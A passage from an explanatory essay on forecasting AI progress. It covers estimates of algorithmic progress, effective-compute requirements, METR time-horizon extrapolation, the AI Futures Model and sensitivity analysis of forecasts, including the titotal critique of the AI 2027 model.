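Few pairs of models match that neatly, so *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits a formula to many models at once. In the formula, a model's error in predicting text depends on its size and its amount of training data, and both count for more in later years. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) cites the central estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8x a year. The interval around it runs from 2 to 22 months, or from 64x down to 1.5x a year.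 It is wide partly because newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Epoch AI cites a narrower range of 1.8x to 5.3x a year, but even that compounds to between 10x and 790x over four years.

Estimates also differ because researchers count different things as methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public model recipes and public training data from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by 12.0x and better recipes by 3.7x. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44x over six years, or 1.9x a year, whereas counting only the recipes gives 1.2x a year.

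Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on how performance is measured. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete and estimates progress at 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x. This figure includes gains from reinforcement learning, the later phase of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Studies of text prediction leave those gains out.

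### Gains that depend on scale

Some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a mixture-of-experts design (a type of sparse model) might make training 1.1x as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4x as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A forecaster who compares the largest runs of different years would attribute the whole 4x to better methods, though developers could get most of it only by doing larger runs. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would therefore slow too.

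Small experiments would miss any algorithmic gains that appear only near the frontier. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, fifty million times less than Grok 4.

Davidson thinks the distortion in AI companies' own figures is probably small, because they are likely to measure progress every few months. At 5x a year, the largest run grows only 1.5x in three months, so there are few new gains from scale. Davidson is guessing about what companies do, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

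### OpenAI's pretraining losses

Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting unseen text, measured before reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, analysed the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

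Steady growth in effective compute would produce the opposite pattern. In the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues use, loss is 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7, where C is compute. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP lowers loss by 0.043, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.030. The numbers would differ for OpenAI's code, but the improvements should shrink in a similar way. OpenAI's effective compute must therefore have grown much faster than before.

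Research itself may not have sped up sevenfold. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, OpenAI put postponed improvements and unused compute to use within a few months, and the earlier rate was unusually low because it included the stall. The losses also depend on both compute and methods, so a forecaster can't tell how fast methods alone improved without knowing the size of each run.

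Loss is also an incomplete guide to capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that loss is an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

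The reverse mismatch appeared in 2026, when the losses of OpenAI's models broke from their trend but broad capability indices did not. To explain it, METR researchers offered the hypothesis in December that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports.

### Compute also pays for research

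Developers find better methods by running experiments, which took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. The past rate of algorithmic progress therefore depended partly on growth in compute. A forecaster who treats the two as independent will count some of compute's effect twice, once as larger training runs and again as better methods assumed to arrive even without more compute.

Suppose compute has grown 4x a year, and each extra 1% of growth in compute for experiments adds 0.95% to the growth of algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues cite this 0.95 figure as an estimate for OpenAI. Methods then improve 4^0.95 ≈ 3.7x a year. If compute growth falls to 2x a year, a forecaster who keeps the old rate for methods expects effective compute to grow 2 × 3.7 ≈ 7.5x a year. A forecaster who assumes that algorithmic progress slows with compute growth expects methods to improve only 1.9x a year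 and effective compute to grow 3.9x. After four years, the first forecast is 14 times as high as the second.

The link between growth in compute and growth in methods also widens the distribution of their combined growth. If the two are equally uncertain and independent, the standard deviation of their combined log growth is 1.4 times that of either one. If log growth in methods is always 0.95 times log growth in compute, the combined standard deviation is almost twice that of compute alone.

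Whitfill and colleagues put this link into a model of METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time. The model has two equations:

- Y = F(A × C)
- dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is compute for experiments and A is the multiplier for better methods. In the first equation, the horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, more experiments speed up progress, and a positive β means each further improvement is harder to find.

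The model then relates the growth rates, meaning the yearly change in each logarithm, in three steps:

1. The horizon's growth is γ × (growth of C + growth of A), where γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more effective compute.
2. For A to grow at a steady rate, A^(−β) × E^λ has to stay constant. The growth of A therefore settles at λ/β times the growth of E.
3. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of research compute, the horizon's growth is γ × (1 + λ/β) × the growth of research compute.

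Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must also have been roughly constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, which means that doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute. With λ/β at 0.95, the horizon should grow 0.454 × 1.95 ≈ 0.89 times as fast as compute on a log scale. In OpenAI's data, the two grew at nearly the same rate, so the estimates are reasonably consistent.

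One test of whether γ is constant used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods but differ in compute. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation in log horizon within each family and benchmark, and 95% after a correction for models trained with an inefficient mix of size and data. The fit flattened somewhat at the top, and two families provide little evidence.

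For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown delays a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033. If success has to be 80% likely instead of 50%, the delay is seven years, because more of the growth in the horizon happens after the slowdown. The slowdown delays a one-week horizon by two years in the main version of the model, and by seven in a version where γ falls as compute grows.

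Progress since then has been too fast to fit the past ratio of about one to one between growth in horizons and growth in research compute. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow 10x a year. At the past ratio, research compute would also have to grow 10x a year, but OpenAI's total compute grew only about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025. Reinforcement learning probably explains part of the gap.

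Research done by AI systems may explain some of the rest. The model assumes that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. When Whitfill and colleagues add human staff, halving compute growth still slows horizon growth by about 45%, but they don't count AI agents as staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes this as evidence against the view that extra labour helps little when compute is scarce. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, when there is far more AI labour per chip.

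### Setting a compute requirement

One way to forecast when a milestone will arrive is to estimate how much effective compute it requires. In each simulated future, the milestone arrives in the first year when effective compute exceeds that requirement.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors used the human brain and evolution to estimate how much compute transformative AI would require. It defined transformative AI as AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, and its median date was 2050. The lowest anchor was the computation a person's brain does while growing up, which is about 10^24 FLOP over 30 years at a common estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. Training Grok 4 took some 500 times as much without producing transformative AI, so that anchor was too low, at least for the methods developers have used so far. The highest anchor, all the computation in evolution, is many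 orders of magnitude larger, and biology alone doesn't show which anchor is closer to the actual requirement.

Tom Davidson's takeoff model replaces the single threshold with a gradual transition. It estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to perform all research tasks than to perform 20% of them. As AI takes over tasks, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends the idea to the whole economy. Training compute determines what share of work tasks AI can do, while compute for running models determines how much AI labour is available for them. Automation increases output, part of which pays for more compute.

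Epoch AI's Direct Approach of 2023 gets the requirement from pretraining loss. The milestone is a model whose scientific writing a human judge can't tell from an expert's over roughly the length of a paper. With median values, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The judge reads about 21,000 tokens. Epoch AI's 80% interval is 2,000 to 222,000.
2. A human judge needs about 53 times as much text as a statistically ideal one, so the ideal judge would need about 400 tokens.
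3. By a formula that Gundlach and colleagues give, an ideal judge with a 5% error rate needs about 2.65/ΔL tokens, where ΔL is the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss. For 400 tokens, ΔL is about 0.0067.
4. With Epoch AI's central scaling law, the smallest gap that C FLOP can achieve is about 943 × C^(−0.154). Reaching 0.0067 takes roughly 10^33.5 FLOP with 2023 methods.

Epoch AI treats this as a soft upper bound, since developers may automate research without imitating human text so closely. It therefore moves every requirement closer to 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest run at the time, by a factor of 5/7 on the log scale:

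log₁₀ C′ = 25 + (5/7) × (log₁₀ C − 25)

A requirement of 10^32 becomes 10^30, and the 10^33.5 above becomes 10^31.1. The 5/7 fraction looks like a judgment, reflecting Epoch AI's view that the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high. It also shrinks the distribution's spread to 5/7 of its original width, so an adjustment meant to lower the requirement also makes the forecast look more certain. Epoch AI separately lowers the probability of requirements that past training runs have already met.

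Combining this with projections of spending, hardware and methods gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050. The median was 2029, and the 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI said this was not its overall view. Anyone reproducing the result will need to check the inputs, because the main text gives training spending growth of 2.5x to 3.5x a year, while the simulation notes still contain an earlier range of about 1.3x to 1.9x.

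This method is very sensitive to guesses about the length of text. Because the exponent in the scaling law is so low, a tenfold change in length changes the compute requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude. The 80% interval for length, which came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, therefore spreads the requirement over 13 orders of magnitude on its own, before the rescaling. The method also uses a loss that leaves out reinforcement learning, so GPT-4o and o3 would come out nearly equal.

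Supporters of requirement-based models can reply that the distribution should be very wide when nobody knows the requirement. These models can also cover milestones that have no benchmark, and they show how a change in chips or spending would move the forecast date. The objection that effective compute may not be a single number is harder to answer. *GATE* acknowledges that its version of effective compute ignores data and can't represent methods whose benefits vary with scale.

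### Extrapolating a benchmark

The alternative is to extend the trend in what AI systems can already do. To measure a system's time horizon, METR records or estimates how long skilled people take on many tasks, mostly in software, then has the system attempt them. It fits an S-shaped curve to the system's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

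With a steady doubling time D, the wait for a target horizon is

D × log₂(target / current horizon)

The best public models had a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. Reaching a work-month, or about 167 hours, takes log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6 more doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, this would take about 9.5 months, until September 2027. At the 7-month doubling time that METR measured for 2019 to 2025, it would take about 18 months, until mid-2028.

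We can turn this into a distribution by treating 3.6 and 7 months as the ends of an 80% interval for the doubling time. The median doubling time is then 5.0 months, and the median wait is 13 months. If the current horizon also has an 80% interval, from half to twice its estimated value, drawing both at random gives an 80% interval of roughly 7 to 21 months for the wait.

An error of that size in the current horizon is quite possible. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. Its top is 3.6 doublings above its bottom, or 13 months of progress at the current pace. METR has since added harder tasks, and a trend fitted to many models is less sensitive to an error in one model's horizon.

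The faster doubling time may not last. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including METR's. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fit best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. If the speed-up came from rapid growth in reinforcement learning, it could fade once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute, because it can then grow only as fast as the total.

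A more basic objection is that horizons depend on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, horizons would reach years or decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but only hours or days at 90% reliability. Models are weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A one-month horizon on METR's tasks therefore doesn't mean AI can do any job a person does in a month.

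Benchmark extrapolation nevertheless has an advantage over compute requirements, because each new model provides a measurement that can prove the trend wrong. The forecaster still has to decide which horizon corresponds to a milestone such as automating all coding.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, starts from a benchmark and adds the feedback between AI and research. Its AI Futures Model has three stages:

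1. Coding: the stage ends with an Automated Coder, at which point an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them: the stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, at which point a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
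3. Self-improvement: AI research continues without human help until AI beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and then goes further.

All three include the same feedback loop. Human and AI labour, together with compute for experiments, produce better methods, which raise effective compute and make AI labour more productive. The loop can speed up, or it can fade as ideas become harder to find and the growth of compute and staff slows.

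For the Monte Carlo simulation, each forecaster sets a distribution for the uncertain inputs. These include how fast horizons double today, what horizon an Automated Coder needs, how strongly a shortage of compute limits research and how quickly research taste improves. The probability of reaching a milestone by a given date is the share of simulated histories that reach it by then.

One important input is whether each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less, any number of doublings takes less than three years in total, so the horizon becomes infinite by then. The project's forecasters think some acceleration of this kind is likely, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. But forecasters can't determine the rate of acceleration from the trend so far, and small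 differences in that rate change the forecast dates a great deal.

Partly because of this weakness, the AI Futures Project added two other ways in August 2026 to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was currently 2x, that its excess over 1x doubles every 5 months, and that it will be 20x when the Automated Coder arrives. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

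The horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. The project also acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. Uplift is also hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported 4x uplift in a survey, while a METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low.

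The forecasters then adjust the model's output by judgment. In August, Brendan Halstead lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, mainly because the model seemed overconfident. Eli Lifland moved the date later to allow for data shortages and unknown mistakes in the model, but shortened the later stages because the model leaves out automated chip research and production. Kokotajlo adjusted the output only slightly. The AI Futures Project had earlier attributed part of the gap between the two lead forecasters' dates to intuition about how fast coding agents are improving.

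The AI Futures Project's dates moved earlier throughout 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave median dates for an Automated Coder of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland), partly because horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. The largest revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed on a log scale, it contributes a speed-up of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7x. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

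Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded by keeping only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. They compared the result with simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered for a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
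| Trend in research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple feedback model | during 2027 |
| Exponential trend in self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |

After weighing these results, all the forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. For both forecasts, they assumed that no one would deliberately slow development by much.

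Filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model's structure is right. But when fewer than 4% of histories pass the filter, those that do have unusual inputs, and the result depends on parts of the distributions that the forecasters had little reason to specify carefully. When the filter also required a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026, the predicted dates became later. Lifland and colleagues hadn't yet decided why the original model was wrong.

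The METR estimate behind the filter is uncertain, and a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3x to 3x is plausible. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. In late 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offered another explanation for the speed-up. The pace of OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have received the same one-time boost from reinforcement learning a year later. If that is the main cause, the 1.7x is too high and the filter selects the wrong histories. Davidson would reply that progress did get faster either way. If AI labour wasn't the cause, research must be yielding more progress for a given amount of effort, which would also strengthen the feedback loop once AI does the research.

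## Finding which assumptions drive the result

A Monte Carlo simulation gives the width of a forecast but doesn't by itself show which inputs make it wide. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which measures the width, from sensitivity analysis, which traces it back to the inputs. A forecaster can trace the width by changing one input at a time, splitting the variance among the inputs, or changing the model's structure.

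### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test holds every input at its median, moves one of them from its 10th percentile to its 90th, and records the result at each end. Forecasters usually draw the effects as horizontal bars with the longest at the top, called a tornado diagram. For the largest training run at the start of 2030, with its median of 2.1 × 10^29 FLOP, the bars would have these ends:

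| Input | Low result (FLOP) | High result (FLOP) | High / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster cost | 3.6 × 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^30 | 33 |
| Growth in chip speed | 1.1 × 10^29 | 4.1 × 10^29 | 3.9 |
| Growth in chip price | 1.2 × 10^29 | 3.8 × 10^29 | 3.3 |
| Utilisation | 1.2 × 10^29 | 3.6 × 10^29 | 3.0 |
| Duration | 1.3 × 10^29 | 3.4 × 10^29 | 2.7 |
| H100 speed | 1.5 × 10^29 | 3.0 × 10^29 | 2.0 |
| H100 price | 1.5 × 10^29 | 3.0 × 10^29 | 2.0 |

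The bars can also be lopsided. The AI Futures Project's simple forecast of the Automated Coder has three inputs, and Daniel Kokotajlo's medians for them put the milestone 21 months after August 2026. Raising the required coding uplift from 20x to the full model's 32x adds about 4 months. Shortening the time it takes the uplift's excess over 1x to double, from 5 months to the 3.5 months implied by Anthropic's staff surveys, subtracts 6 months. Current uplift matters far more. The wait is 13 months at the surveys' 4x but 44 months at Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04x, because an excess of 0.04 has to double almost nine times to reach the 19 needed for 20x.

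The test can miss an important input if its effect depends on other inputs. Suppose the training-run model also has a power limit. With everything else at its median, the run uses about 5 GW, so moving the limit from 8 to 32 GW changes nothing and its bar has no length. Yet in the full simulation, a 16 GW limit lowered the result in about a quarter of the draws.

Saltelli and colleagues use geometry to explain the problem. If each input's range is one side of a cube, moving one input at a time never reaches the corners, where several inputs are extreme together. All the tested points lie inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube. With three inputs, that sphere fills about half of the cube. In higher dimensions, the equivalent share is only 3.7% for the seven inputs in the table and 0.25% for ten. Missing the corners matters when the model has limits or feedback, but not when a formula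 only multiplies and divides, because each input then changes the result by the same factor whatever the others are.

### Splitting the variance

Variance-based methods let all the inputs vary together. For a result Y and an input X, the first-order index is

S = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

To calculate the numerator, the forecaster fixes X at one value, averages Y over all the other inputs, repeats this for many values of X, and takes the variance of the averages. The index is the fraction by which the variance of Y would fall, on average, if the forecaster learned the true value of X.

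The total-effect index also counts everything X does in combination with other inputs:

S_T = E[Var(Y|all inputs except X)] / Var(Y)

The total-effect index of an input X is the fraction of the forecast's variance that would remain, on average, if the forecaster learned every input except X. If the inputs are independent and their effects add up, each input's first-order and total-effect indices are equal, and each set of indices sums to 100%. When inputs interact, the first-order indices sum to less than 100% and the total-effect indices sum to more.

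In the training-run example, the inputs' effects add up on a logarithmic scale, so each input's share of the variance is its squared log standard deviation divided by the sum of those squares. Cluster cost accounts for about 66% of the variance, growth in chip speed for 10%, growth in chip price for 7%, utilisation for 6%, duration for 5%, and the H100's speed and price for about 3% each. The bars understate the dominance of cluster cost, because its bar is 2.6 times as long as the next one on a log scale while its share of the variance is almost seven times as large.

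The indices change if Y is compute itself rather than its logarithm. Cluster cost then has a first-order index of 34% and a total-effect index of 90%, while utilisation has 1% and 18%. The first-order indices sum to only 41%. The rest of the variance comes from interactions, because an extra $100 billion buys much more computation if chips are fast and well used. Most of the variance on this scale also comes from a few enormous runs, so the logarithm is the better choice for a quantity uncertain by a multiple.

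Limits create interactions even on a log scale. If the result is the smaller of two independent lognormal limits with the same median and spread, each limit has a first-order index of 43% and a total-effect index of 57%. Learning one limit tells you less about the result when the other might be lower.

The first-order index is the right one for choosing what to research. The forecaster needs the total-effect index to decide whether an input can safely be fixed at a single value, because an input with almost no effect alone may still matter in combination with others, as utilisation does above.

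For a model too complicated for a formula, a computer can estimate both indices by simulation, provided the inputs are independent:

1. Draw two separate sets of N random combinations of the inputs, A and B.
2. For each input, make a copy of A in which only that input's values come from B.
3. Run the model on A, B and all the copies.
4. For the total-effect index, take half the average squared difference between the results from A and from the copy, and divide by the variance of Y.
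5. For the first-order index, subtract A's result from the copy's, multiply by B's result, average over all the combinations, and divide by the variance of Y.

With d inputs this takes N × (d + 2) runs, or 9,000 for seven inputs and an N of 1,000. A forecaster who has 10,000 ordinary draws can get a rough first-order index without new runs. To do this, the forecaster sorts the draws by one input, cuts them into 50 groups, and divides the variance of the groups' average outputs by the total variance of the output.

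Correlated inputs make the shares harder to interpret. If cluster cost and growth in chip prices have a correlation of 0.5, the first-order index for price growth falls from 7% to 2%. This happens because faster price growth then also suggests larger budgets, and the two effects on compute nearly cancel.

### Where research would narrow the forecast

Knowing cluster cost exactly would shrink the factor on either side of the median from 8.7 to about 3.5. Knowing the other six inputs exactly, but not cost, would shrink it only to 5.8. Halving the spread of cost on the log scale, to an 80% interval of about $72 billion to $416 billion, would help more than knowing those six inputs, shrinking the factor to 4.7.

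A researcher who wants a narrower forecast for 2030 should spend most of their time on what a company could pay for one cluster, which depends on its likely revenue, how much it can borrow, and how much of its spending would go to hardware for a single run. Utilisation is easier to study, but learning it exactly would only reduce the factor from 8.7 to 8.1. The shares don't measure how much it is possible to learn, though. Chipmakers announce their plans years ahead, but investors haven't yet decided what they will pay for in 2029, so some of the uncertainty about cost will remain however much work goes into it.

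The shares also depend on the ranges the forecaster chose. If $30 billion to $1 trillion is a 90% interval instead of an 80% one, cost's share falls from 66% to 54%. If the top of the range is $300 billion, as the IEA's investment figures suggest, it falls to 45%. Cost still ranks first in both cases, but a forecaster could lower its rank by giving it an unreasonably narrow range. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may be tempted to adjust input ranges when an honest analysis gives an inconveniently wide result, and they recommend checking for this.

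### Why the ranking depends on the question

An input can account for most of the variance and still hardly affect the answer someone needs. In the training-run example, the probability that the largest run exceeds 10^28 FLOP is 96%, and still about 90% if the cluster costs only $30 billion. The probability that it exceeds 10^30 FLOP is 18%, but this rises to 58% with a $1 trillion cluster and falls close to zero with a $30 billion one. Research on cluster cost would therefore be nearly useless to a regulator with a 10^28 FLOP threshold but very valuable to one with a 10^30 FLOP threshold.

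Epoch AI's forecast of the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP gives yet another ranking. Epoch AI varied one input at a time, either between its conservative and aggressive scenarios or between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and measured the relative change in the count.

At first, the count is very sensitive to how many models come within a factor of ten of the largest run, because when the largest runs are only a few times 10^26 FLOP, every model above the threshold is in that range. By 2030 this input matters relatively little. All three scenarios put the largest runs far above 10^26 FLOP after 2028, so most models that pass the threshold will use much less compute than the largest run.

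Two other inputs matter more consistently. One is how compute is distributed across models, which Epoch AI tested by comparing the 2010 distribution with the 2017 one. Switching between years this different can change the count by up to a factor of two. The other is the total number of models released, which matters more over time as 10^26 FLOP goes from a frontier amount of compute to an average one.

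Investment has a smaller effect than either, although it matters most for the size of the largest run. The count is the number of models multiplied by the share above the threshold, and that share can't exceed 100%. If 60% of models are already above 10^26 FLOP, extra investment can raise the count by at most two-thirds, while doubling the number of models doubles it. Investment should matter more for a higher threshold. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, no model passes 10^28 FLOP until 2029, compared with 2027 in the aggressive one.

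Hardware efficiency and training time matter least. Epoch AI says this is because they are uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10, while investment in 2030 is uncertain by a factor of about 300. But its scenarios for 2030 run from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of 33. The factor of 300 may come from comparing $1 trillion with the roughly $3 billion that a leading cluster cost at the start of 2025, but that ratio would measure growth rather than uncertainty. Reusing the 300-fold figure as the interval for cost would widen the training-run forecast from a factor of 8.7 on either side of its median to a factor of 23.

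Kumar and Manning forecast nearly the same count with a different kind of model. They project total AI compute, assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, then divide that training compute among models of different sizes. Their result depends strongly on the share of each year's training compute that goes to the largest run, particularly when that share is low. If the largest run uses 50%, at most two developers can train a model that large, but if it uses 5%, twenty can. The share was 46% in 2020 and 15% in 2022, so past data doesn't narrow the range of plausible values much.

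Both forecasting models are therefore sensitive to how concentrated compute is, and the two tests together are better evidence that concentration matters than either alone. The forecasts differ by about a year. Kumar and Manning's median is 81 AI models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148, while Epoch AI's median reaches 80 by the start of 2028.

### Changing the structure

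None of these tests can detect an error in the model's equations, because every run uses the same ones. To test the equations, the forecaster has to build a version of the model with different equations and see how much the result changes.

The AI Futures Project did this in December 2025, when it replaced the timelines model behind AI 2027. Its median for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, and the forecasters said that remodelling had changed their views more than new data had. With Eli Lifland's median inputs, the old model gave January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon was faster than the last, or September 2028 if the doublings were steady. The new one gave December 2031. Lifland and Kokotajlo broke down the five-year difference from the earlier date as follows:

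| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | about 2 years later |
| Compute for experiments added as an input | about 1 year later |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | about 1 year later |
| Other inputs revised | about 1 year later |

The first two rows change the model's structure and account for about three of the five years. The old model left out diminishing returns, so a lasting doubling of research speed would have doubled the growth rate of software efficiency forever. New time horizon results, in the last row, account for only about 0.6 years. But data can also move the forecast a long way. Within three months of the new model's release, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

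The most disputed structural choice is the shape of the time horizon curve. When Kokotajlo switched the new model from accelerating to steady growth in December 2025, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. But with the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent AI models, steady growth gave 2030. The effect of the curve's shape therefore depends on the doubling time, which changing one assumption at a time would not reveal.

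### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the original AI 2027 timelines model. It mainly criticized the accelerating curve, which the forecasters had weighted at about 40% to 45%. On that curve, the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time, so the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, regardless of its starting value or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. A Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035. The 10% figure was one of the most influential numbers in the model, but the forecasters had entered it without any uncertainty.

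titotal also showed how little the data could settle. Two curves with three fitted parameters each matched the 11 available data points about equally well, yet one became infinite by 2030 while the other reached only a few months. Six plausible stories about the same data put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to never.

Some of the problems were in the code. When run backwards, the model implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, though one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools added only 3% to 30%. The published method also fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand. They replied that the curve had informed those dates and that they should have explained this more clearly. A sensitivity test would have exposed the mismatch, because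 changing the benchmark scores would not have changed the result.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding errors. Correcting the error that caused the backwards run pushed the median later by nine months. With all the fixes, including some from another critic, the forecast from the time horizon version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

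They defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. They argued that the horizon must eventually become infinite, and that long tasks all draw on the same planning and error-correcting skills, so going from one year to two may take less progress than going from one minute to two. They rejected the nanosecond test because an AI with such a short horizon would have a much longer doubling time, so a fair test would change both the horizon and the doubling time.

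That answers the nanosecond test, but it doesn't support any particular rate of acceleration. Even if the curve must eventually bend, it could do so at a horizon of a week or a century. The forecasters acknowledge that they are very unsure about its shape, and their later model treats the rate as uncertain. Horizons have since grown faster than the long-run trend of one doubling every seven months, but a faster steady trend and an accelerating one would explain this equally well.

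The two sides also disagree about what a model this uncertain is useful for. titotal thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on it and should prefer plans that work across a wide range of outcomes. Lifland replies that someone deciding whether to start law school has to assume something about when advanced AI will arrive, and that an explicit model is better than intuition alone. Both positions are compatible with using the model, provided its users treat the curve as one of the uncertain inputs.

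### Simplifying the model

A forecaster can also test structure by removing most of it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cuts the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to 8. One reason was that the parameter for accelerating horizons could by itself move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model leaves out time horizons and has two equations:

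- dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)
- f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so automating half of all tasks doubles the labour on each of the others. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. As effective compute grows, f approaches 100% but never reaches it.

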